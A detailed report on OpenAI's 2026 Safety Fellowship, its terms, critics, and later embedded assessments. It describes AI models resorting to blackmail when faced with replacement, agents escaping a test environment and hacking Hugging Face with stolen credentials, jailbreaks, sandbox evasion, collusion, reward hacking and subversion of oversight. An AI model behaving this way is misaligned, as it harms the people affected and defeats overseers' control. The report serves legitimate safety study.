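OpenAI invited applicants from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy, human–computer interaction and related fields. It valued research ability, technical judgment and execution more than credentials, and it required reference contacts. Fellows can work remotely or alongside one another at Constellation, a nonprofit AI safety research center in Berkeley. They get a monthly stipend, mentoring, compute support and API credits, but no internal access. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark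 (a standard test for comparing models), by the end of the fellowship.

OpenAI gave the pay in the application form, not the announcement. Scholars World, a Nigerian website that lists scholarships, has a detailed copy of the form's terms. The site is a weak source for OpenAI's pay, and it makes at least one small mistake, listing reference letters where OpenAI asked for contacts. Its pay and compute figures are probably right, though, because they match those of a similar program at Anthropic, and because nine of the 16 potential mentors it names also appear on MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page about OpenAI employees who mentor for a separate fellowship.

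According to that copy, fellows receive $3,850 a week for 40 hours' work and compute "as needed, up to ~$15,000 per month". OpenAI prefers them to be in Berkeley, where they can meet their mentors, and supports J-1 visas and some kinds of student work authorization. They work mainly with open models and public APIs.

Applicants didn't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, but OpenAI was looking for people who "can code well in Python" and who wanted to move into full-time empirical safety research. This makes the invitation narrower than the announcement suggests, because a social scientist or ethicist who doesn't program was welcome to apply but would not have fitted the description well.

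The potential mentors include Jenny Nitishinskaya, who co-wrote the anti-scheming study, as well as Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whose dismissal in October came less than a month after the program began.

### What one fellow costs

The stipend totals $80,850 (21 weeks at $3,850 a week). The program lasts just under five months, so compute at $15,000 a month adds at most about $75,000. The total is up to about $156,000 per fellow, slightly more than a Superalignment fellow got for a full year.

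The actual cost to OpenAI could be lower, because the compute figure is a ceiling and OpenAI can presumably supply credits for its own models for less than it charges customers. It could also be higher, because the sum leaves out the mentors' time, the workspace and whatever OpenAI pays Constellation.

OpenAI didn't say how many fellows it would take, so the total cost can't be calculated from the announcement. Ten fellows would cost about $1.6 million, and 48 would match the $7.5 million that OpenAI had given the UK's Alignment Project two months earlier.

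The allowance of $15,000 a month is enough for serious experiments. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days. Suppose, in round numbers, that a modern chip sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and rents for $3 an hour. The same computation would then take one chip 150 days, or 3,600 hours, and cost $10,800, which is less than one month's allowance. But the allowance doesn't let fellows run that kind of experiment on OpenAI's commercial models, so lack of access limits research on how OpenAI aligns its newest models more than money does.

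### The seven priority areas

OpenAI named seven areas, "among others", without defining them. Outsiders can do useful work in all seven, but they are most limited in mitigations, privacy and misuse, where the most important evidence is often in customers' data or in models without their safeguards. Past work by Anthropic's fellows and the projects that OpenAI's safety staff have proposed for MATS give a fair idea of what would fit.

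*Safety evaluation* means testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. When they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, models from different developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. A fellow could run this experiment through public interfaces, but would need internal access to compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training and find out when the behavior appeared.

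A fellow working on *ethics* might give a model the same medical dilemma in ten languages and compare its advice with survey answers from speakers of each language. API credits and a survey budget would cover that. If the advice were harsher in one language, the fellow could show the difference but couldn't search OpenAI's training data for the cause.

Researchers who study *robustness* look for conditions that make a model fail and ways to prevent the failure. One of the MATS projects involves universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. The attacker develops them against one set of defenses, then tests them on another, because an attack that works only on the defense it was built for is much less worrying. A fellow can do this with public models, as far as OpenAI's usage policies allow, and can retrain an open model to resist the attacks. OpenAI's staff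 handle changes to the safety training of its commercial models.

*Scalable mitigations* are presumably safeguards that keep working as the number of users and attacks grows, without a person having to examine every case. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards for its more dangerous models. A fellow could build something similar with an open model. The hard part would be estimating how often it blocks harmless requests. If a filter stops one harmless request in 1,000, a service with ten million harmless requests a day will block 10,000 of them. Made-up test questions are a poor guide to that rate because real users write things that no researcher would think of. Those users' messages would be a better guide, but they are on OpenAI's servers.

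The same problem affects *privacy-preserving safety methods*. OpenAI's staff have proposed work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A company could in principle scan embeddings for signs of abuse without anyone reading the conversations. But an attacker may be able to recover some of the original wording from them, and a fellow could use public texts to measure how much. Testing whether the method catches real abuse requires real conversations, which OpenAI has good reason not to give to outsiders.

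*Agentic oversight* suits outsiders better. In one of the MATS projects, a coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited permissions, and must ask a second model for any more permissions. A fellow could build this from public models and study whether the agent gives up after a refusal, asks again with a better reason or looks for a way around the restriction. The two models might also collude. None of this requires OpenAI's records, but another project on the page does, because it uses production data, meaning data from systems in actual use, to build tests for monitoring a model's reasoning.

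The last area is *high-severity misuse domains*, which probably include biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic's fellows built agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, as well as two previously unknown flaws. In studies like this, a public model may refuse to help with an attack, which shows only that its safeguard worked. To find out what the model could do without the safeguard, the researcher needs a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's staff have also proposed testing defenses against people who open throwaway accounts, which would be hard to do well without account records.

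Interpretability and scalable oversight, two of the main subjects of Fast Grants, aren't on the list. An applicant with a good project in either field could probably still have found a mentor, since Tom Dupre la Tour works on interpretability and Micah Carroll on deception and scalable oversight. Their selection as mentors suggests that the omissions don't reflect a shift away from long-term alignment toward the safety of current products.

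Open models are enough for a lot of that work. Anthropic's fellows released a tool for tracing some of the internal steps an open model takes to reach its output. In another project, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the data. The effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A fellow could study this without seeing any company's secrets, but only OpenAI's staff could check whether it had happened in OpenAI's own training.

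### How it compares with other fellowships

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) described the program as part of a wider trend of AI companies funding outside research. The Anthropic Fellows Program is the closest match. The other main alternatives are the Astra Fellowship, run by the nonprofit Constellation, and MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in Berkeley and London.

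Details of the other programs come from Anthropic's March 2026 job posting and its page for the January 2027 cohort, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Astra (empirical stream) | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 21 weeks | Four months, sometimes extended | About five months | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months |
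| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week in March 2026 | $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Stipend for the basic program | $80,850 | About $67,000 | About $42,000 | $19,200 |
| Compute per month | Up to about $15,000 | About $15,000 | Up to $15,000 | Up to $16,000 for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
| Access to models | Mainly open models and public APIs; no internal access | Mainly open models and public APIs | Not specified | Not specified |
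| Place | Berkeley preferred, or remote | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley, with a second site in London; rarely remote | Berkeley or London; remote case by case |
| Visa support | J-1 and some student visas | None | J-1 and some student visas | J-1 for the US |
| Selection | Application and references; tests and interviews; interview with mentors | Application and references; tests and interviews; research discussion | Application; coding test and references; work tests; interview | Application to a field, then to particular mentors; both sides rank each other |

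OpenAI and Anthropic pay the same, about twice as much as Astra and well over twice as much as MATS, although free housing in Berkeley makes up some of the difference. The programs offer nearly the same amount of compute. OpenAI's clearest advantage over Anthropic is for foreign applicants, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows and requires them to already have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

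MATS may be the better choice for a project that needs more than five months. More than 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, and it pays $7,680 a month. A fellow who took the full 12-month extension would have about 15 months in all and receive roughly $111,000 in stipends. OpenAI's announcement did not mention extensions.

OpenAI's announcement rules out internal access for fellows altogether. Anthropic's fellows also use mostly external tools, though the word "primarily" in its posting leaves room for exceptions. The restriction is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI takes its fellows less seriously than Anthropic does, and much better evidence that fellowships of this kind are limited in what they can do at either company.

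More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to full-time jobs at Anthropic. In its March posting, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, which may not mean the same thing as publishing work. These are good results for a four-month program, but Anthropic chooses fellows from a large pool of applicants, and many might have done well anyway. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at selective full-time programs.

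### Constellation's role

Three of the four programs depend on the same nonprofit, Constellation, whose research programs team supports the Astra Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI fellowship. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the Berkeley workspace. OpenAI directed applicants' questions to a Constellation email address, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes OpenAI's program as "run in collaboration with Constellation".

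This probably explains why the programs look so alike. The OpenAI terms share whole sentences with Anthropic's, including the one about not needing a PhD, and the visa terms match Astra's almost word for word. OpenAI seems to have adopted a format that Constellation already knew how to run. Fellows benefit because the center receives more than 300 visits a week from people in the field. A fellow funded by OpenAI may have lunch with researchers funded by its main competitor.

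Constellation's independence from OpenAI doesn't make the fellowship independent. The mentors work for OpenAI, and Constellation's *Finding, connecting, and supporting top talent in AI safety* doesn't list the fellowship among its own programs. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify whether fellows sign a contract with OpenAI or with Constellation, though that contract would settle several of the questions that matter most to an outside researcher.

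### What OpenAI left open

The most important of these is whether fellows can publish without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI requires a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output, but didn't promise that it would be made public. A benchmark kept for OpenAI's own use would meet the requirement as written. OpenAI probably does want most of the work published, since it asked for research "relevant to the broader research community". Still, it was more definite about public results with its Superalignment grants, and Anthropic also states in its posting that the goal is a public output.

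OpenAI also didn't say whether it would review fellows' findings before publication. Some review would be sensible, because a fellow who discovers a reliable way to get bioweapons advice out of ChatGPT should tell the company before telling everyone else. But a right to delay publication for a few weeks is very different from a right to prevent it, especially if the finding is embarrassing rather than dangerous. The terms on Scholars World don't mention a right to do either.

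They don't cover who owns the results. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms*, from an earlier program, let applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals. That is only a partial precedent, because a proposal is different from the software or data a project produces. Fellows also develop their work with OpenAI's employees, which could make ownership harder to sort out.

According to the application form, applicants who pass the first two stages have a live interview with one or more potential mentors, so OpenAI's researchers have at least some influence over who is selected. Constellation may do the early screening, as it does for Anthropic. It isn't clear who makes the final decision or whether anyone outside OpenAI and Constellation takes part.

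It is also unclear who chooses the research questions. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and the fellows choose among them and shape them. Most MATS fellows in the OpenAI stream work on something that fits their mentor's current research. If the Safety Fellowship works the same way, its fellows are independent in the sense that they aren't employees, but OpenAI has a large say in what they study. That is a reasonable way to train new researchers, but it is less suitable for finding problems that the company hasn't thought of or would prefer not to look into.

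The announcement does not oblige anyone at OpenAI to act on fellows' findings or reply to them. The Next Web described the program as directing researchers toward safety questions "at arm's length from the company". A mentor who likes a result can take it to colleagues who build the models, but a fellow has no formal way to do so.

OpenAI also didn't commit to a second round. The word "pilot" suggests that it might run one, but the company didn't explain how it would judge whether the first had succeeded.

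## How commentators and safety researchers received the fellowship

OpenAI announced the fellowship on its social media accounts at 12:12 p.m. on 6 April 2026. A few hours earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article, about 18,000 words long, includes a short passage on what had happened to the company's safety teams. The Next Web reported that Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. The timing became critics' main objection to the program.

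Few safety researchers discussed the fellowship publicly. Several said a lot about OpenAI that week, but they were responding to the investigation or to a policy paper from the same day, in which OpenAI offered a separate fellowship.

### What The New Yorker reported

Farrow and Marantz wrote that OpenAI had closed "many of its safety-focussed teams" and named two, superalignment and AGI Readiness. crypto.news credited Farrow with documenting three closures in 22 months, but the third was not in his article with Marantz. It was probably Mission Alignment, which The Next Web (TNW) had added to the list. A later TNW article also counted three closures but replaced Mission Alignment with Preparedness. Two of the four teams named in these articles are doubtful examples, because Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission and did not study models, and OpenAI denies that it disbanded Preparedness.

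The investigation also covered a change on OpenAI's Form 990, the return that American nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service each year. Farrow and Marantz wrote that OpenAI had left safety out when asked for its "most significant activities". That is true, but the full wording on the form is "mission or most significant activities". OpenAI's answer for 2024 gives only the mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and does not mention any activities, such as developing ChatGPT.

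OpenAI did change the wording of its mission. On the form for 2023, it referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form omitted both "safely" and the clause about money. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who collected OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024, points out that the IRS can use such answers to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission and should stay tax-exempt.

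All of this was public before April. The form came out in November 2025, and Fortune (2026) ran the story in February, after Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the missing word.

OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that its "mission did not change", and their article partly supports this. They write that by early 2018 the company already had a mission statement with the wording it later used on the 2024 form, so OpenAI did not write a new, weaker mission for the form. But it did drop a reference to safety from a document that has legal consequences and that became public a month after the company restructured as a for-profit.

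The Next Web presented the missing activity and the deleted "safely" as two findings by The New Yorker, but both describe the same change to one line of the form, and Farrow and Marantz didn't mention the deleted word. The Next Web also wrote that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims, although the investigation includes several of the company's replies.

Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A company representative asked what they meant by the term and added, "That's not, like, a thing."

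The quote is terrible, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's research. The representative was handling a press request and may only have meant that OpenAI doesn't use the term. Mowshowitz was "somewhat sympathetic" for that reason in *OpenAI #16*, though he thought the representative should have known what the words meant.

The term "existential safety" isn't very obscure. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on it, and Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI got an F, as did every other major company except Anthropic, which got a D, and Google DeepMind, which got a D-minus. Altman's answer in the article is more worrying than his representative's. He insisted that he still prioritized safety, but when the reporters pressed him for specifics, he offered "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

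### Was the timing deliberate?

The website crypto.news wrote of the announcement that "the timing is the story", and another website, Tech Jack Solutions, found the timing "hard to read as coincidental". Neither offered evidence beyond the order of events, which Tech Jack Solutions took from The Next Web. Tech Jack Solutions had been unable to verify the New Yorker article.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the day because of the investigation. It could have done so, because it knew an article was coming. Farrow and Marantz had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times, including in February, and had put individual allegations to the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI also knew the publication date.

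The program must be older than the article. By midday on 6 April OpenAI had an application form, a workspace at Constellation, an email address there for applicants, and dates that ran to the following February, which would have taken more than a few hours to arrange. The simpler explanation for the program is that Anthropic had been running a nearly identical one since early 2025, though a suspicious reader could argue that OpenAI had at least two months' warning and may have prepared the program with bad publicity in mind.

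The policy paper doesn't settle the matter, because two announcements on one day would fit a publicity schedule fixed weeks before and an attempt to crowd out a damaging story equally well. Even proof that OpenAI chose the hour on purpose would mostly be evidence about its press office, and wouldn't change what a fellow could find out with five months and $15,000 of compute a month.

### Reactions to the fellowship itself

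The most substantial criticism came from The Next Web, which described the program as working "at arm's length from the company, rather than restoring internal safety infrastructure". "Arm's length" is only partly accurate, because fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems but are mentored by its researchers. No outside fellowship, including Anthropic's, could restore a company's internal safety infrastructure, so the Next Web's criticism is really about what else OpenAI should have been doing.

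Other outlets were less careful. OpenAI still had its alignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness teams when crypto.news ran a story under a headline saying that the company's "Internal Safety Teams Are Gone". Tech Jack Solutions fairly pointed out that OpenAI had called the program a pilot, "not a standing commitment", but it wrongly described Constellation, a separate nonprofit, as OpenAI's workspace.

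Trade publications mostly relayed the fellowship's terms, including Help Net Security for security specialists, in *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, and Campus Technology for people in education. Notebookcheck wrote in *OpenAI launches Safety Fellowship pilot* (2026) that the fellowship "adds another formal safety-focused initiative" to the company's efforts. This is the opposite of crypto.news's interpretation, and neither outlet compared the fellowship with what OpenAI was doing internally.

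Many people in the effective altruism movement work on the risks of advanced AI, and some of them are among OpenAI's sharpest critics. *Safety Fellowship*, a notice on one of the movement's websites, summarized the program for potential applicants and listed the lack of internal access among the terms without criticism.

The Next Web had predicted that safety researchers would debate whether a fellowship could be "a meaningful substitute for in-house alignment research". Little of that debate appeared in public. Mowshowitz, who covers OpenAI closely, picked out three stories about the company that week: the New Yorker investigation, the policy paper and its purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show. He didn't include the fellowship, and he thought the week's main news came from Anthropic, whose new model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

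The lack of commentary is hard to interpret. It may just mean that a small pilot with terms already familiar from Anthropic gave people little to argue about. Constellation also supports three of the main fellowships in the field, so many of those best able to judge the program probably knew someone involved in it. Either way, the lack of commentary doesn't show whether the safety community welcomed or rejected the fellowship.

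### Reactions to OpenAI's safety work that week

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded most directly to the claim that safety research at the company had ended. roon, a member of the alignment team, wrote that the team "continues to exist" and is among OpenAI's largest research programs and among those with the most compute. roon added that team closures usually have "more to do with people than functions".

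That fits the two closures Farrow and Marantz named, since both teams ended when their leaders left. It fits less well with Rosie Campbell's reasons for leaving after AGI Readiness closed.

roon has firsthand knowledge and an obvious interest in defending the team. Outsiders can confirm part of the claim. OpenAI's alignment researchers had been publishing steadily, and OpenAI ran the fellowship announcement on its alignment blog as well as its main site. Nobody outside can confirm the part about compute, and it may also mean less than it seems to. Suppose that one research program used 80% of a company's research compute, a second used 5%, and eight others shared the rest. The second would rank near the top with a twentieth of the total.

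Austin Wallace, another participant in the exchange, then asked roon whether people on the team worked on what most would call existential safety, even under a different name. roon answered "no more or less than the original superalignment team" and listed the work: confessions, looking for deceptive behavior, and supervising models' chains of thought. roon argued that anyone who saw no value in this work would have seen none in the superalignment team's work either.

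Mowshowitz largely accepted that, but it didn't reassure him. He called the work "mostly mundane alignment", meaning that it improves current and near-future systems in the hope that the methods will still help later. He thought it was worth doing, but he had never believed it could lead to safe superintelligence, and he had been saying so since OpenAI announced the superalignment team in 2023. He also thought OpenAI had no serious strategy for aligning superintelligent systems, had broken its promises on compute, and spent less on alignment than would be wise even for purely commercial reasons.

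Mowshowitz, one of OpenAI's harsher critics, and an OpenAI employee agreed that alignment research was continuing there, but disagreed about whether that kind of research could ever be enough. Counting the teams OpenAI closed doesn't help answer that question, because Mowshowitz would have had the same objection if the superalignment team had survived.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the New Yorker reporting confirmed his warnings about Altman's honesty. He didn't mention the Safety Fellowship. He suspected that the policy paper was "another Altmanian attempt to distract", meant to draw attention away from OpenAI's finances.

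Marcus also asked whether readers would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Formally, Altman can't, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But the committee depends on what the company's managers tell it, so Marcus still had a good case for outside review. The fellowship doesn't provide that review. Fellows can publish a worrying result about a model already on sale, but they have no say in whether OpenAI releases the next one.

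### The other fellowship

OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, was about how governments should prepare for superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz's summary, its proposals included a public wealth fund, shorter working hours paid for by productivity gains, audits of AI companies, and "model-containment playbooks" for containing a dangerous AI system that is already out in the world. OpenAI also offered a fellowship for people to study such ideas.

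Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about a different fellowship from the Safety Fellowship when he said that a fellowship "does not quite discharge your duties to the civilization you're gambling with". The one he described was for investigating "public wealth funds and four-day workweeks" along with the containment plans. Neither wealth funds nor working hours are among the Safety Fellowship's seven priority areas.

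Soares's reasoning would partly apply to the Safety Fellowship, although he didn't apply it himself. He was glad that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of losing control of powerful systems, but thought that a company which believed this should say openly that AI was "horribly dangerous" and that it would prefer much slower progress worldwide. On that view, funding research isn't enough, though someone who accepts it could still think the safety research worth paying for. Soares also wrote that OpenAI "employees" insisted existential safety wasn't a thing, but the quote came from one representative.

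Most of the other reactions Mowshowitz collected were about the paper's sincerity. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, called it a "cynical comms document" and challenged OpenAI to prove him wrong with "costly actions". OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin the year before, when he was working on a California AI bill. Adrien Ecoffet, who led a group of OpenAI researchers that suggested many of the proposals, replied that skepticism was reasonable and that "at this stage these are just words".

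### Can outside fellows replace researchers inside the company?

The most serious charge against the program, that OpenAI was replacing its own researchers with fellows, can be tested. The Next Web raised it as a question and crypto.news implied it in a headline, but none of these critics argued it in detail.

OpenAI could easily replace the hours of work it lost when it broke up the superalignment team. The roughly 25 people left on the team would have worked about 1,300 weeks in a year, as much as 62 fellows working 21 weeks each. Fellows would have less experience on average and would leave after five months, but OpenAI could certainly afford them. At up to $156,000 each, 62 fellows would cost at most just under $10 million.

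Access is much harder to replace. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with negotiated access to its systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about *subversion* that its six assessors would study over four months. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. A fellow with API credits and open models could make some progress on three of the four questions.

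| Question | What a fellow could do | What requires internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Does training encourage subversion? | Retrain an open model and look for the effect | Compare copies of an OpenAI model from different stages of its training |
| Can tests bring it out? | Test released models | Test models before release |
| Does it happen while OpenAI uses its models internally? | Almost nothing | Examine records of that use |
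| Would the model's reasoning give it away? | Study open models that show their full reasoning | Read the full reasoning of OpenAI's newest models |

Fellows can do real research, but someone inside OpenAI has to check whether the results hold for its own models. Fellows also usually get access to a model only when customers do, while an employee who finds a problem during training can argue for changing the training.

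Insiders know things that aren't recorded in any system. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point about the embedded assessors in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agreed that they had less access than employees. Fellows have even less access than the assessors. A good mentor can make up for part of this, for example by telling a fellow that an idea has already failed, as long as the mentor is free to discuss the work.

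Outsiders have an advantage in studying OpenAI's own conduct. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project testing how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI's researchers know those tests better, but they would be evaluating their own work or their colleagues', and the public would have to take the company's word for the result. Former employees had also complained about limits on publishing research that might embarrass OpenAI.

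The Safety Fellowship offers only some of that advantage. Fellows aren't employees, so their careers depend less on the company. But OpenAI pays them, its researchers interview and mentor them, and it hasn't said whether it can hold back their findings. Fellows also can't see the internal tests, so they can't do what Transluce is doing. This makes them worse placed than an embedded assessor to check on OpenAI, though the lack of access matters less for research on general methods.

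Researchers can do some safety research on training without access to an AI company's internal systems. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. One suggested project is to test whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while adding as little as possible to its ability to attack them. A researcher can train a model to find and repair flaws, and measure both abilities before and after. An OpenAI fellow, with up to about $75,000 of compute over the program, could attempt something similar.

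OpenAI's best reply to the charge that the fellows will replace its own researchers is that it never proposed this. Its announcement does not present the fellows as a substitute, and two months earlier the company had described its grant to the UK's Alignment Project as an addition to internal research. It also told Farrow and Marantz that it would continue to invest in its work on safety.

This refutes the idea that OpenAI had announced a substitute, but the company could still have been cutting internal research while it funded more outside research. Only staff and compute figures from before and after the closures could settle that, and OpenAI hasn't published them. The closest available evidence is roon's post, which suggests a large internal program.

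The fellowship's design is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's, so it isn't evidence of a cut to safety research. People read OpenAI's program differently because OpenAI had closed safety teams, including one to which it had promised compute.

The fellowship could even add to OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI has not promised its fellows jobs, but if it hired them at the rate Anthropic hires its own fellows, a group of 20 would supply about seven new researchers. They would then have the internal access they lacked as fellows.

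## From the announcement to December 2026

According to the timetable Help Net Security reported in April, the fellowship was due to finish the twelfth of its 21 weeks on 6 December 2026. A web search that day found no fellows' names, project descriptions or research results. It is unclear how many people applied or how many OpenAI accepted.

This is weak evidence about how the program is going. One search can easily miss a mention on a personal website, and OpenAI doesn't expect fellows to finish their papers, benchmarks or datasets until 5 February. The missing names will matter more later, because readers need them to tell which papers came out of the fellowship. The same information is missing for the Superalignment Fast Grants.

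By the end of the program's third week, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of the 16 potential mentors. It is unclear whether either had taken on a fellow. Korbak connects his dismissal to OpenAI's response to an incident in July.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Altman's pledge

That month OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

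Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company starts using its own models long before it sells them, and a misaligned model could do damage in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures. An outsider who tests only the model can't find out whether OpenAI's monitors cover every place where the model is running, or what the staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo also pointed to models' ability to recognize tests, which had complicated its own 2025 study with OpenAI.

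Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. On 12 September, two days before the fellowship was due to begin, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, calling it "employee-like access".

How much that covers depends on the details. Nine days later, a group of AI policy researchers published GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which took it to include a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. They recommended that companies start with how they monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They wanted the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

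The next day, OpenAI set out its own terms, naming four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use before it is fixed. It is harder to justify for a finding that one of OpenAI's safety tests is badly designed, since publishing that would rarely help an attacker much.

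### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni by 2 October, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the news, which The Wall Street Journal had reported first. OpenAI publicly explained the firings on 9 October, after the three had posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

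OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In a post on X, it said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not describe what they had done. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Tech Times UK reported an allegation that some of the material had gone to an outside AI safety organization.

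The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" *was* his job, and he says the company gave him no more detail. NPR's reporting supports his description of his job, because it identifies him as OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, the subject of the 2025 paper he co-wrote with Korbak. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

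Both accounts could be largely true. If a company's rules forbid sharing a document without approval, and an employee removes what he considers sensitive and sends the rest, the company can truthfully say that he broke its rules even though he was careful and was doing his job. An outsider would need to see the rules and the messages to judge between the two accounts.

Balesni's claim about motive is harder to support. Less than six weeks after its statement, OpenAI announced that it would let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep METR out. But METR would now be working under a negotiated agreement, and a company that mainly wanted to control what its employees told outsiders might have made the same two decisions.

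The researchers also wrote that they feared "internal and external communications" about their dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire them. If Korbak really doesn't know which of his messages caused the trouble, his former colleagues probably don't know either, and their safest course is to tell outsiders less.

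Fellows would notice that sooner than most people, because they depend on mentors for anything they learn about OpenAI's internal work. After October, a mentor who knows that an idea has failed has more reason to wonder whether telling a fellow would count as mishandling sensitive information. There is no public evidence that any mentor has withheld such a warning, and OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by giving mentors a written rule.

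In their letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

### What the four assessors agreed to do

OpenAI announced the first of these arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Assessor | Task | Length | Access | Payment | Publication |
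|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Not known | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Not known | Model internals | Not known | Findings as the work proceeds |
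| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not known | Copies of the model from that run, its recorded behavior and monitoring records | Not known | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | None | One report, with redactions |

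Apollo Research has the broadest remit, covering the four questions about subversion. It plans one report on whether training encourages subversion and a second on the other three. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo unreleased models, *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training) and records of the changes researchers made to the training.

Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI shows why checkpoints matter. The two organizations found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for, and over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. An evaluator with only the finished model might see this tendency but could not tell whether the last month of training had reduced or increased it.

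METR has the most freedom within its assignment. OpenAI picked the training run, but METR can decide what to look for in it, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can search the records of what the model did and run experiments to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

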